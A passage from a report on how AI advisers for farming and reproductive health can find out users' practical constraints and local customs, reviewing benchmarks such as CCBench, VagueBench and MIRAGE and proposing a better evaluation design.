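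All the questions concerned preferences, and all the errors violated requirements that the participant had already seen. The assistant never contradicted an answer, and people might have noticed the errors more readily if it had. A reply that respected their answer seems to have made the whole subject feel settled. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this effect came from the conversation or from the personalised text, because the parts covered by questions always matched the participant's choice, while the other parts matched a random choice. Participants also didn't have to live with the decision, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

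An AI farm adviser could easily make the same error. It asks a farmer whether she prefers urea or a blend, she answers "urea", and it recommends a bag that costs more than the limit she gave in her first message. The recommendation matches her answer, so she sets off for the shop.

### Checking the draft against every known constraint

The assistant therefore needs one more step after it has received the answers and drafted its advice. It should collect every constraint from the whole conversation, from stored memory and from anything it looked up, then compare each with the draft:

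| Known constraint | Where it came from | What the draft says | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sells urea but no blends | Her answer to a question | Buy urea | Met |
| She can spend 2,000 shillings | Her first message | One bag at 2,600 shillings | Not met |
| She can't travel this week | Her second message | Buy from the village shop | Met |

The second row fails, so the assistant has to change the draft and check it again. If the shop sells half bags for 1,300 shillings, the revised advice fits. If it doesn't, the assistant should ask her which requirement she would relax. The assistant would have caught the error in the smart-lock reply by making the same comparison, since a two-week delivery can't meet a one-week deadline.

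Zheng and colleagues recommend extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that the questions covered, because users are least likely to notice errors there. A developer should check the rest too, since people also accepted 43% of replies with errors elsewhere. Leaving the checking to users is risky even when they are experts. One information specialist told Taylor that only about 1% of the chemists and engineers who received conflicting figures evaluated them properly. Some of the others took the first number on the pile or averaged them all.

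The assistant should also show the check, because its record of a constraint may be wrong and the farmer is the person most likely to notice. It is better to give the values side by side than to show a row of ticks, since Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as covered could strengthen the impression that it needs no further attention. The assistant could say, "Half a bag costs 1,300 shillings, and you said you could spend 2,000. I'm relying on what you told me about the shop's stock, and I haven't confirmed that the dealer sells half bags." The farmer can then correct either figure, and she knows what to ask before she pays.

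The experiment didn't test this remedy, so nobody knows how much scrutiny it would restore. A developer could find out by repeating the study with deliberate errors in the displayed values and counting how many people catch them. The automatic comparison would be useful even if few people did, because it can correct advice that breaks a requirement before the farmer sees it. It can't catch constraints that nobody has mentioned, so the assistant still depends on its earlier questions to find those.

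## Handling local customs

A custom can stop someone from following advice, just as a shortage can, but people are less likely to mention a custom. Suppose a young married woman in Nepal asks an assistant which contraceptive would suit her. It recommends a copper coil and tells her where to have one fitted for free. But she lives with her husband's parents, and nobody in that house starts a treatment until her mother-in-law agrees.

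If a woman only wants her mother-in-law's opinion before going to a clinic, the custom of asking is a preference, and she can go without asking. If she can't leave the house without permission, the custom is a feasibility constraint. The assistant doesn't know which is true, or whether her household has the custom at all.

### Why customs are harder to find out than stock or law

An assistant can, at least in principle, look up a dealer's stock, which is the same for every customer, and a tenancy law, which covers every tenant in the state. But no register records who decides about contraception in a particular household, and the family next door may do things differently.

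Users may not state a local custom directly. *Between Myths and Metaphors* (2025) describes how people in conservative settings rely on euphemism and local expressions when they discuss sexual and reproductive health. Chatbots can often follow the literal words of such a conversation and still miss what the person means.

People also disagree about their own customs. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US about situations where a local norm conflicted with somebody's preference, such as waiting for the host before eating when the food is getting cold. Participants agreed with each other least when the situation was set in their own country, possibly because they had a simpler picture of places they knew less well. A model that has learned about Nepal mostly from outsiders' descriptions could also have too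 simple a picture of its customs.

Guessing from a name or a turn of phrase is risky for the same reason. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier research in which models associated names with cultural attributes, especially for Korea, India and Russia. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wu and Le gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as foods and hobbies, and asked for five films. All five models changed their recommendations in response to cues associated with Black users, but none did for cues associated with white users.

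Health advice can go wrong in the same way as film recommendations, and do more harm. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that one model, OLMo, often mentioned health risks more common among Black people even to users who had said they belonged to another racial group.

### How CCBench tests adaptation to customs

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adapt to customs that a user has revealed only in earlier conversations. It has 60 imaginary users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user has 18 past conversations with an assistant and then asks 52 health questions taken from online forums, which gives 3,120 test cases.

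The norms came from Mosaica, a library of cultural profiles that experts compile by interviewing communities. A language model condensed each profile into 13 to 20 norms and linked every norm to one or more values. For example, one Nepali norm is that the person may defer to family elders or male heads before accepting treatment. It is linked to two values, family duty and respect for hierarchy and tradition.

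Each persona randomly receives a score of +1 or −1 for every value, depending on whether it holds or rejects that value. Its stance on a norm depends on the average:

*μ* = (sum of its scores for the norm's values) ÷ (number of those values).

The persona follows the norm if *μ* is positive, avoids it if *μ* is negative and is neutral if *μ* is zero. A woman who holds both values has *μ* = 1 and follows the norm about elders. If she feels a duty to her family but rejects hierarchy, *μ* = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the test leaves out the norm for her, although she might need careful advice more than anyone. The stance also describes only her own values. A woman who rejects both values may still need her household's permission to visit the clinic.

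GPT-5.2 wrote the past conversations. The researchers filtered out direct statements of identity but kept clues such as "Namaste". Personas explicitly mentioned practices such as deferring to elders, while habits of speech, such as saying yes just to show they are listening, appeared only in how they wrote.

For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist item describing what a suitable reply should do. For a woman who follows the norm about elders, the item might be to suggest a way of involving her mother-in-law. For one who avoids it, the item might be to treat the decision as hers alone. GPT-5.2 then marked each item as met or unmet. These are its own results as one of the five models tested, in per cent:

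| What GPT-5.2 received | Norms followed | Norms avoided | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.5 | 47.3 | 24.8 |
| Past conversations | 6.5 | 51.7 | 28.7 |
| Past conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 | 52.5 | 30.7 |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2 | 50.9 | 36.1 |

When given the past conversations, GPT-5.2 adapted to 6.5% of the norms that personas followed and 51.7% of those they avoided. Most of the second score came from its default behavior, since it scored 47.3% on avoided norms when it knew nothing about the persona. A reply that never mentions elders, for example, already suits someone who doesn't want them involved.

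Failure to infer the norms explains only part of the low scores, since GPT-5.2 scored just 36.1% overall even when given the norms explicitly. The checklists may also have been too demanding. Chinese personas had nearly 16 norms each on average, and the full Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates that contain a 4. A reply to one question that covered all of a persona's norms would be long and unnatural.

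The grader was unreliable too. On a sample of 50 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues call the scoring a robust proxy for human judgment, which seems generous, because the grader and a person would agree 62.5% of the time if each marked three-quarters of the items as unmet at random. The grader was also told to favour "unmet" in unclear cases, which probably hurts accuracy most where a reply has to mention something to pass.

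The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The gap between followed and avoided norms is more believable, because it appeared in all five models and the scores without any history largely explain it.

Models adapt more easily to standards that a whole country shares. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models chose units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit to suit the user. Given two clues, the best models could name the user's country almost perfectly when asked, but they often still answered in the wrong unit. Instructing the models to work out the user's background first largely closed this gap in the stronger ones. The similar instruction in CCBench helped GPT-5.2 much less, perhaps because knowing someone's country is enough to tell which temperature scale they use but not who makes decisions in their home.

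### True and false norms, with and without a country

Models follow a norm much more readily when the question is directly about it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built 9,261 scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. The documented norm is to open it later. The researchers varied whether the prompt named the country and whether it stated the true norm, a false one or none. The table shows how often three open models gave advice that matched the documented norm, in per cent:

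| What the prompt stated | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| False norm | 28.4 | 25.7 | 44.6 |
| Country and false norm | 17.9 | 17.1 | 44.0 |

Naming the country made a true norm more persuasive. It also made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept a false norm, although it should have helped them reject it. It hardly affected Qwen's response to false norms. The models usually had the knowledge needed to reject the false norm. When the researchers blocked the models' internal access to it, Llama's score on cases it could answer from the country alone rose from 25.5% to 88.9%, and Gemma's rose from 17.6% to 85.7%.

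The way the prompt presented the norm mattered more than whether the norm was true. When the prompt attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, each of the three models gave the right advice in less than 8% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the models gave the right advice in 43% to 91% of cases.

An assistant that finds a web page called "Family life in Nepal" is likely to believe whatever the page says. A developer could tell it to treat such claims as possibilities to check with the user. But if a user writes that her mother-in-law decides, a guide to Nepal can't show that she is wrong about her own home.

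Fine-tuning on corrections of false norms raised the models' scores on false norms to between 85% and 93%, but lowered their scores on true norms by about five to seven points. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. They tested only small and medium-sized open models, in English, and took the correct answers from one guide.

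### Generating norms for a situation

An assistant could also write down the norms that might apply before it answers. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to do this and passed its output to a second model, which wrote the reply. If a user asks for advice on sunscreen, for instance, the first model might supply a norm about clothing for the second to take into account.

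The training data started from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. Another model turned each norm into one or more short scenes in which someone had followed the norm, broken it, or not yet acted. The norm generator learned to recover the norm from the scene.

On 483 questions from a benchmark called SafeWorld, the share of replies that included at least one expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. On average, the share of a reply's claims about norms that matched the expected ones rose from 31.7% to 53.2%. Most of this gain didn't depend on the special training, since an untrained version of the generator reached 74.1% and 49.3% with three examples in its prompt. When people blindly scored replies to 50 of the questions, the untrained version did slightly better than the trained one, though the difference could easily be chance. The generator was also about twice the size of the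 model that wrote the replies, so some of the benefit may come from consulting a larger model.

A reply can match the expected norm and still be wrong for the person who asked. The method also doesn't measure how confident the generator is, and the results on false norms suggest that the second model would often accept a mistake. The method's advantage is that it writes the norms out, so a person or another program can inspect them. For the woman in Nepal, the generator might produce "Elders often take part in decisions about treatment." The assistant could use that line to decide what to ask her, rather than treat it as a fact about her.

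### Grading rules written for another country

An assistant's test scores may fall when a developer adapts it to local customs. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, studied Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives sexual and reproductive health information to women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They tested it on 330 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by doctors. It answered 244, and the automated grader gave consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

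When asked what fitting a coil costs, Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals do it free and that a pharmacy charges about 150 to 300 rupees for the device. The grading criterion required the answer to mention American insurance cover and give a price in dollars. When asked whether breastfeeding in public is legal, Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy. It lost marks for leaving out American law and the differences between countries.

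A fair grader has to know whom the assistant serves, because these criteria are clearly wrong for a service in Mumbai but easier to defend for a general assistant. The question about breastfeeding named no country, so an answer about India alone would mislead most people who might ask it.

Fitting local customs can also become an excuse for a weak answer. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, crying every day and sleeping badly, and asked for medicine, perhaps herbal. The chatbot Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. To meet the criterion, it had to name antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation. But Myna Bolo could have told her that effective medicines exist and that a doctor can prescribe them, which would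 be useful wherever she lived.

The paper presents seven chosen examples and doesn't count how many of the 244 scores were unfair. Its authors include the two reviewers and staff of the charity that built the chatbot. The paper still proposes a sensible remedy, which is to keep HealthBench and add dated, region-aware checks of what an answer needs to achieve. For example, "Gives the cost in the user's health system" would replace "mentions US insurance".

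### Inferring, asking or offering options

Researchers and developers disagree about what an assistant should do when it suspects that a custom matters. It could infer the custom and adapt without saying so, which spares the user a potentially embarrassing question and works reasonably well for units of measurement. For family decisions, the assistant is more likely to be wrong, and the user can't correct an assumption she doesn't know about. Yan and colleagues found that instructing a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping, so that isn't a dependable safeguard either.

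Asking about practice gives the user control. "Does anyone else need to agree before you go to the clinic?" is better than "Are you Nepali?" or "Are you Hindu?", because neither identity would tell the assistant who decides. The first question also works for a woman in London whose family has the same custom. But even a careful question can suggest that something is shameful or expected. *OpenBloom* (2026), which examines AI-written questions about reproductive health, notes that there is little research on how such questions carry stigma.

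An assistant can sometimes avoid asking about a user's customs by giving advice that suits several of them. If a user needs more iron, it can suggest both lentils and meat as sources without asking about her religion. Careful wording can also avoid assumptions about the user. When a user asked Myna Bolo about a late period, it suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", which didn't presume that she was sexually active in a place where sex before marriage is taboo. The response lost points on HealthBench because it didn't mention sexual activity explicitly.

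Offering options is probably the best default when it adds only a few words. It works less well for the coil, because a reply that covered every possible arrangement of family authority would be tedious and might read like a list of stereotypes. In that case the assistant should ask the user, and use what it has inferred only to choose its first question. CCBench doesn't test whether this works, because the models had to answer each health question in a single reply.

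### When a custom conflicts with health or rights

Some customs are easy to accommodate safely. For example, a user who fasts during Ramadan can often take a once-daily medicine after sunset. Other customs are dangerous to accommodate unchanged. CCBench's norms include stopping a prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade and putting off care until an illness is severe. A model may be right not to go along with these, so a higher score for following norms isn't always better. The assistant can acknowledge the custom but should still say plainly what could happen if the user stops the medicine early.

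The conflict is sharper if the woman in Nepal wants contraception and her mother-in-law forbids it. One practical argument for working through the family is that advice may never be carried out if it ignores the person in charge. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a study of maternal health chatbots, found that relatives influenced whether women used the chatbots, both by mediating and by consenting on the women's behalf. It recommends designing chatbots to support decisions that families make together. Another argument is that a woman who defies her family on a chatbot's advice bears the consequences herself.

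However, many women turn to a chatbot because they can't ask at home. In *How a chatbot builds women's agency*, the Indian health charity ARMMAN describes its chatbot as a safe space that fills the gap between doctors' advice and incorrect advice from relatives or social media. Sending a woman back to her mother-in-law for advice would defeat that purpose. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that personal agency and protection from harm should guide the reply when a custom conflicts with what the user says she needs.

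Respect for tradition doesn't settle the matter. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a rule to choose the reply least likely to offend any non-Western tradition. Read literally, the rule favours the mother-in-law, who may well take offence if the assistant tells the woman the choice is hers. But the woman belongs to the same tradition, and the rule gives no reason to count only the elders' view of it.

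The answer she gets may also depend on which model she uses. In Borah and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B nearly always favored the cultural norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini gave more weight to personal preference. Those scenarios were mostly about etiquette and allowed only two answers, so the models might behave differently when asked about contraception.

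A reasonable compromise is to give her the same medical facts as anyone else and let the custom affect only how she acts on them. The assistant can ask whether she wants her family involved. If she does, it can help her prepare for the conversation. If she doesn't, it can explain which methods are easier to keep private and help her find out whether the clinic will treat her without telling anyone. It should also check whether anyone else can see the conversation. The Women's Media Center describes a girl in the Indian state of Jharkhand who shares a phone with her family and uses it to ask a chatbot when her periods will start, a question she would never ask her mother.

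## Testing whether a model finds out about constraints

The first large tests of clarifying questions came from research on web search and dealt mostly with unclear meaning. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) presented Qulac, a dataset based on 198 search topics. People search for the same topic, such as "dinosaur", for different reasons, and Qulac lists 762 such reasons across its topics. Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions about each topic and answered them as someone with each reason would, producing more than 10,000 questions with answers. A search system picks one of these questions, reads the answer and searches again. When the researchers always picked the most useful question, a single answer more than doubled how often the top result was relevant.

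*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of a competition called ClariQ, which added the decision of whether to ask a clarifying question at all. A system first scores from 1 to 4 how much a request needs clarification, then picks a question. For the request "What is Fickle Creek Farm", one possible question was whether the user wanted the farm's location, and the user answered that they wanted to know where to buy its products. ClariQ counts any question with more than one possible answer as ambiguous, which would include the farmer's question about yellow maize. But its examples are about what the user wants to find, and the farmer has already made that clear.

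In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) tested how models handle ambiguous questions without asking the user anything. They took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and found that about half had more than one good answer. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, for instance, could refer to its premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. A model has to list every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. This is close to a conditional recommendation, except that the annotators could find all the cases by searching Wikipedia, which doesn't list what a village shop has in stock.

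### VagueBench

VagueBench, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues' *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tests missing information more directly. It takes 250 complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant and removes part of each. For example, one complete request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The *intent-vague* version replaces the request for a summary with "Work on this article" but keeps the five bullet points and the economic focus. The *fully vague* version is "Help me work on this article". On average, intent-vague requests keep 77% of the original information and fully vague ones keep 19%.

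The model can answer immediately or ask questions for up to ten turns. A language model that has the complete request replies as a *simulated user*. The simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it, and otherwise gives an unhelpful reply such as "you decide for me".

In one example the user types "Palo Alto Japanese food". They want a restaurant recommendation for a business dinner near University Avenue, at about $120 a head, preferably with a private room. Three measures describe how well a model handles such a request:

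- The *asking rate* is the share of requests to which the model's first reply is a question. It should be high for vague requests and low for complete ones.
- The *information acquisition rate* is the number of hidden pieces of information the model learns, divided by the number of turns it spends asking. It covers only conversations in which the model asked something.
- *Coverage* compares the final answer with the complete request. It is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, which falls when the answer contains unsupported assumptions, and *R* is recall, which falls when it leaves something out.

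Suppose a model asks where in the city the user wants to eat and for what occasion, then asks about the budget. It has learned three things in two turns, so its acquisition rate is 1.5. The complete request has seven parts, counting Palo Alto, Japanese food and the wish for a recommendation. If the answer respects every part except the private room but adds two assumptions, that the user wants sushi and a table outdoors, *P* is 6/8, *R* is 6/7 and coverage is 0.80.

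These are the results for vague requests, with asking rates in per cent:

| Model | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
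| Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt that encouraged asking | 38.4 | 47.2 | 0.50 |

The acquisition rates of the unprompted models mean very little. GPT-5.4 asked about only four of the 250 intent-vague requests, so its rate there is based on four conversations. Coverage is also hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 0.58 on the complete requests, where nothing was missing, so much of the coverage it loses has causes other than failing to ask.

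With the prompt that encouraged asking, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question about 42.8% of the complete requests, up from 1.6% without it. This was slightly higher than its rate for intent-vague requests. The prompt made the model more likely to ask in general, but hardly any better at recognising which requests needed a question. A test that contained only vague requests would have made the prompt look like a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to ask, which led to far fewer questions about complete requests.

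A model may not need to ask about every vague request. Most people who read "Work on this article, five bullet points" would guess that the user wants a summary, and they would usually be right. Zhang and colleagues had two graduate students judge 100 vague requests, and each thought that at least 96% of the intent-vague ones and all the fully vague ones called for a question. But the students saw the complete request next to the vague one, and Camerer's asset traders showed that people with extra information find it hard to judge as if they didn't have it. The result is convincing for the fully vague requests, which leave little to guess from, but weaker for the intent-vague ones.

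### Choosing between a question and an answer on real farm consultations

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from real conversations on Ask Extension, a US service in which university experts and trained volunteers answer questions about gardens and crops. In one part, which has 6,306 conversations, the model reads a conversation up to one of the user's messages, with any photographs. It should ask a clarifying question if a fact essential to the user's goal is missing, and respond otherwise. To find the missing facts, the researchers had a language model look for later messages in which users supplied new information, usually because the expert had asked for it.

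GPT-4o made the right choice 63.0% of the time, and 65.5% when told to reason first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 57.8% of the time without reasoning and 62.4% with it. Qwen 72B was right only 31.3% of the time without reasoning, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A simple statistical classifier reached 69.8%, ahead of every language model, but it had the advantage of being trained on the experts' behavior in the same kind of conversations.

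A fixed rule scored 98.45% when given a list of the known and missing facts. Dongre and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working out what is missing. That is probably right, but the score is weak evidence for it, because the correct choice was defined by whether an essential fact was missing.

MIRAGE's one great advantage over VagueBench is that many of its missing facts are ones the user had not thought to mention and an expert had to ask for. Its main weakness is that nobody answers the model's question, so it can't show whether the model would have used the answer well. The models it tested are also old, from 2024 and early 2025, and the users were mostly American gardeners and small growers, who can probably buy most inputs easily.

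Another part of MIRAGE tested whether models could identify a plant, pest or disease from a single message. Adding the user's location and the date raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that giving a model a local fact doesn't ensure that it will use it, though location may matter less for identifying a beetle than for recommending a product to kill it.

*KrishokChat* (2026), a Bengali benchmark made from 284 government publications, is closer to the farmers in this report's examples. It includes cases on refusing and clarifying. The researchers also separately collected 1,000 real questions, 300 of them in interviews with smallholders, to check whether good results on the constructed cases carry over to the way farmers ask.

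### Scoring whether the advice respects a constraint

A model can ask a perfect question and still send the farmer to the empty shop. A test therefore needs to score the final advice as well. The October 2026 benchmark *When Empathy Misses the Goal* has a scale from 0 to 3 for this purpose, which it calls feasibility acknowledgment. Applied to a farmer who has said that her shop sells no urea, it might work like this:

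| Score | Label | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignored | Buy urea |
| 1 | Minimised | Urea may be a little hard to find, but try to buy some |
| 2 | Acknowledged | You can't get urea locally. The usual dose of urea is as follows |
| 3 | Integrated | Since the shop has no urea, spread the manure you have |

In the benchmark's own example, a person with $12,000 of credit-card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. One reply, which scores 1, names some coins and mentions the debt, but says that investing a little at the same time "isn't unreasonable". Another, which scores 3, shows that the debt costs $2,880 a year in interest and recommends paying it off first.

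Two outside raters scored 191 replies on the scale and agreed closely with each other (weighted kappa 0.89). The averaged scores of two language models agreed less closely with the raters' scores (0.72), so a developer could use models to screen replies but should have people settle the doubtful ones.

The benchmark's headline results come from a different scale. They give the share of replies in which reassurance took up roughly half the text or more, which ranged from 0% for five of the 18 models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. The bad cryptocurrency reply would not count as a failure on that measure because it is mostly about coins, so a low headline rate doesn't show that a model's advice is feasible. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would find out about a constraint that the user's message leaves out, because the constraints are stated in the message or can be inferred from it,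 and the model replies only once.

Where reliable records exist, a test can check the advice against them. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) used 149 car requests that specified the transmission or which wheels the engine should drive. It compared 3,129 recommendations from seven models with government records and manufacturers' specifications. The researchers then read in full every reply that seemed to conflict with a request, to separate real violations from replies that openly proposed a compromise. The same method would work for fertiliser recommendations if the test included the dealer's stock list.

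Health tests tend to measure whether a model asks for missing information separately from whether its advice fits local conditions. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), HealthBench has one theme for noticing and asking for missing clinical details, and another for adapting advice to local resources and norms. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o failed to adjust for the global health context in 13.7% of cases, o3 in 6.2% and GPT-5 with reasoning in none. A failure rate of zero leaves no room to measure later improvements, and it doesn't show that the model would ask which drugs a clinic has.

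It also depends on grading criteria that Dey and colleagues found unfair to correct Indian answers. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) fixes this for Japan by adapting the criteria to Japanese medicines, insurance and emergency numbers, and having clinicians review them. Translation alone wouldn't be enough. After workshops in Latin America, described in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), researchers argued that culturally suitable health advice also has to deal with infrastructure, geography and local logistics.

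### Newer tests of asking

Several tests from the summer and autumn of 2026 are stricter about what counts as a good question. In *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), an agent must gather the facts of a case before it sets up an optimisation problem. The simulated user knows these facts but answers only the current question. The agent gets no credit for a catch-all question, for a fact the user volunteered, or for a correct assumption that first appears in its final answer. The last rule is valuable because, without it, a lucky guess about a shop's stock would earn the same credit as finding out.

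*RPCBench* (2026) tests recommendations based on faulty requests. It gives a model two points for asking a question that identifies the actual problem, one for a vague question and none for not asking. Similarly, a model that turns down an infeasible request earns full marks only if it explains the specific reason and, where necessary, offers a safe alternative.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gave agents research tasks that they could finish only by noticing an ambiguity and asking about it. Most models scored below 40%, and Qwen3.6-Max scored 12.3%. Some models did badly even though they searched a great deal. Prompts that encouraged asking generally helped, but not reliably. The paper found that recognising the need for a question and asking one that resolves the problem are separate abilities, so a test should report both.

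*An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), a small study, broke 40 requests into about six constraints each and hid a random half of the constraints. A short series of questions recovered 4.9 times as many hidden constraints as a single reading of the request did. The gain was largest for geography, where recovery rose from 0% to 75%. The simulated user was always truthful and could see the full request, so real users would probably supply less information.

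### Constraints that users never write down

VagueBench and the study of candidate sourcing both create test cases by deleting something from a complete request, so the researchers know exactly what is missing. But this limits a test to facts that somebody thought to write down. The farmer's original message didn't mention her shop, so deleting words from it could hide the maize or the yellow leaves but could never produce the case in which the shop has no urea.

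The way requests were selected makes this worse. VagueBench's developers began with more than 100,000 requests and kept only the roughly 5% that passed their filters, which included a check for enough detail. In a separate analysis of 5,000 requests to the same kind of assistant, they found over half lacked critical information. The benchmark is therefore built from the messages of people who were unusually good at saying what they needed, and it contains few examples of what other people leave out.

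A model could learn to do very well on such a test by asking about details people commonly include, such as budget, format and length, and still never ask whether a product is sold nearby. Budget is a partial exception, since people do write it down and it can make advice infeasible.

Test developers could instead start from advice that has already failed. Farmers who told 60 Decibels that they couldn't afford or find an input named constraints that were missing from at least some of their questions. An interviewer could ask each farmer what stopped her and attach the answer to her original message as the hidden fact. Extension agents could supply more of these facts, because they know which constraints farmers tend to discover only when they try to buy an input. This would take more work than deleting words, and it would miss constraints that the farmer herself never identified, but the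 hidden facts would be the kind that keep farmers from following advice.

It would also make writing test questions with one correct answer easier, which Collis and colleagues reported was difficult. If each case specifies a shop, budget and field, the answer has to be correct only for that case.

### How simulated users differ from people

Almost every interactive test of this kind uses simulated users, since hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how this substitution affects the results. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same customer-service agent.

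The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more patient and polite, and they volunteered much more information. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A real customer might say that she wants to return something and give her first name, while a simulated one tends to supply her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase at once. An agent that deals only with simulated customers therefore gets little practice at finding out what information is missing.

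More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one model how people behave made some of its habits more like theirs and others less so, and made it less realistic overall. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users than with people, apparently because those models were bad at following the task. A simulated user can therefore make a test too hard as well as too easy. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found similar gaps when comparing 24 simulated users with real ones in coding and writing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes a growing body of work that finds simulated users too predictable and cooperative. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients' scores didn't predict people's scores.

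A simulated user that cooperates too much also rewards bad questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes one that revealed the next hidden fact whenever an agent asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" Agents trained with it soon asked little else. A farmer who hears that question will probably say no. The researchers switched to a stricter user for training but kept the cooperative one for their main tests, where a vague question could still draw out a hidden fact.

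VagueBench's simulated user avoids this fault because it reveals only information that matches the question. But it is still unrealistic, because it always knows the answer to a relevant question, remembers it correctly and is willing to give it. A real farmer may not have been to the shop for a month, or may not want to discuss money. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject and refuse to elaborate, and that their results are probably an upper limit.

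Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulated users to compare models broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. Evaluators should report whether the models rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so an AI farm adviser for Kenya would need its own comparison between simulated users and Kenyan farmers.

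### A better test

The following design combines the useful parts of these tests. Each case begins with a real request and a local fact that could decide the answer. The developer then writes four versions, which differ in what the fact is and whether the farmer's message states it:

| | Her message doesn't mention the shop's stock | Her message states the shop's stock |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has no urea | Find out, then recommend manure | Recommend manure without asking |
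| The shop has urea | Find out, then recommend urea | Recommend urea without asking |

The two versions on the left start with the same message, so a model that always recommends urea, or always recommends manure, fails one of them. To do well on both, the model has to find out about the stock or give a conditional recommendation. The pairs in CORE-100 similarly detect habitual caution, but there the model can read the difference in the prompt.

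The versions on the right are controls with full information. If a model recommends urea after reading that the shop has none, it is failing to use a fact it was given. If it asks about the stock anyway, it is over-asking. A developer should also include some controls that leave out an irrelevant fact, such as the maize variety when the advice is the same for all varieties. Otherwise a model could learn to ask whenever a message is short.

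The simulated user should answer only the question it is asked, and reply "no" or "not that I can think of" to a catch-all question. In some cases it should say that it doesn't know, and in a few it should give an outdated answer. The model then has to choose between checking with the dealer and giving advice that works either way. In other cases the fact should be in a stock list that the model can open, so the test can penalise the model for asking the farmer for something it could have looked up.

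A reply succeeds if this farmer could carry it out and it would treat the problem. It must do both, because "wait and see" is always feasible but may lose the crop. A program that has the shop's stock and the farmer's budget can often check the first condition. An agronomist should judge the second, at least for a sample of replies. A conditional recommendation should count as a success if the branch that applies to this farmer is correct, even if the model asked no questions. The grader must be given the facts for the version it is marking, or it may mark correct answers wrong, as Li and colleagues' grading model did.

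### Comparing a model that always asks with one that asks selectively

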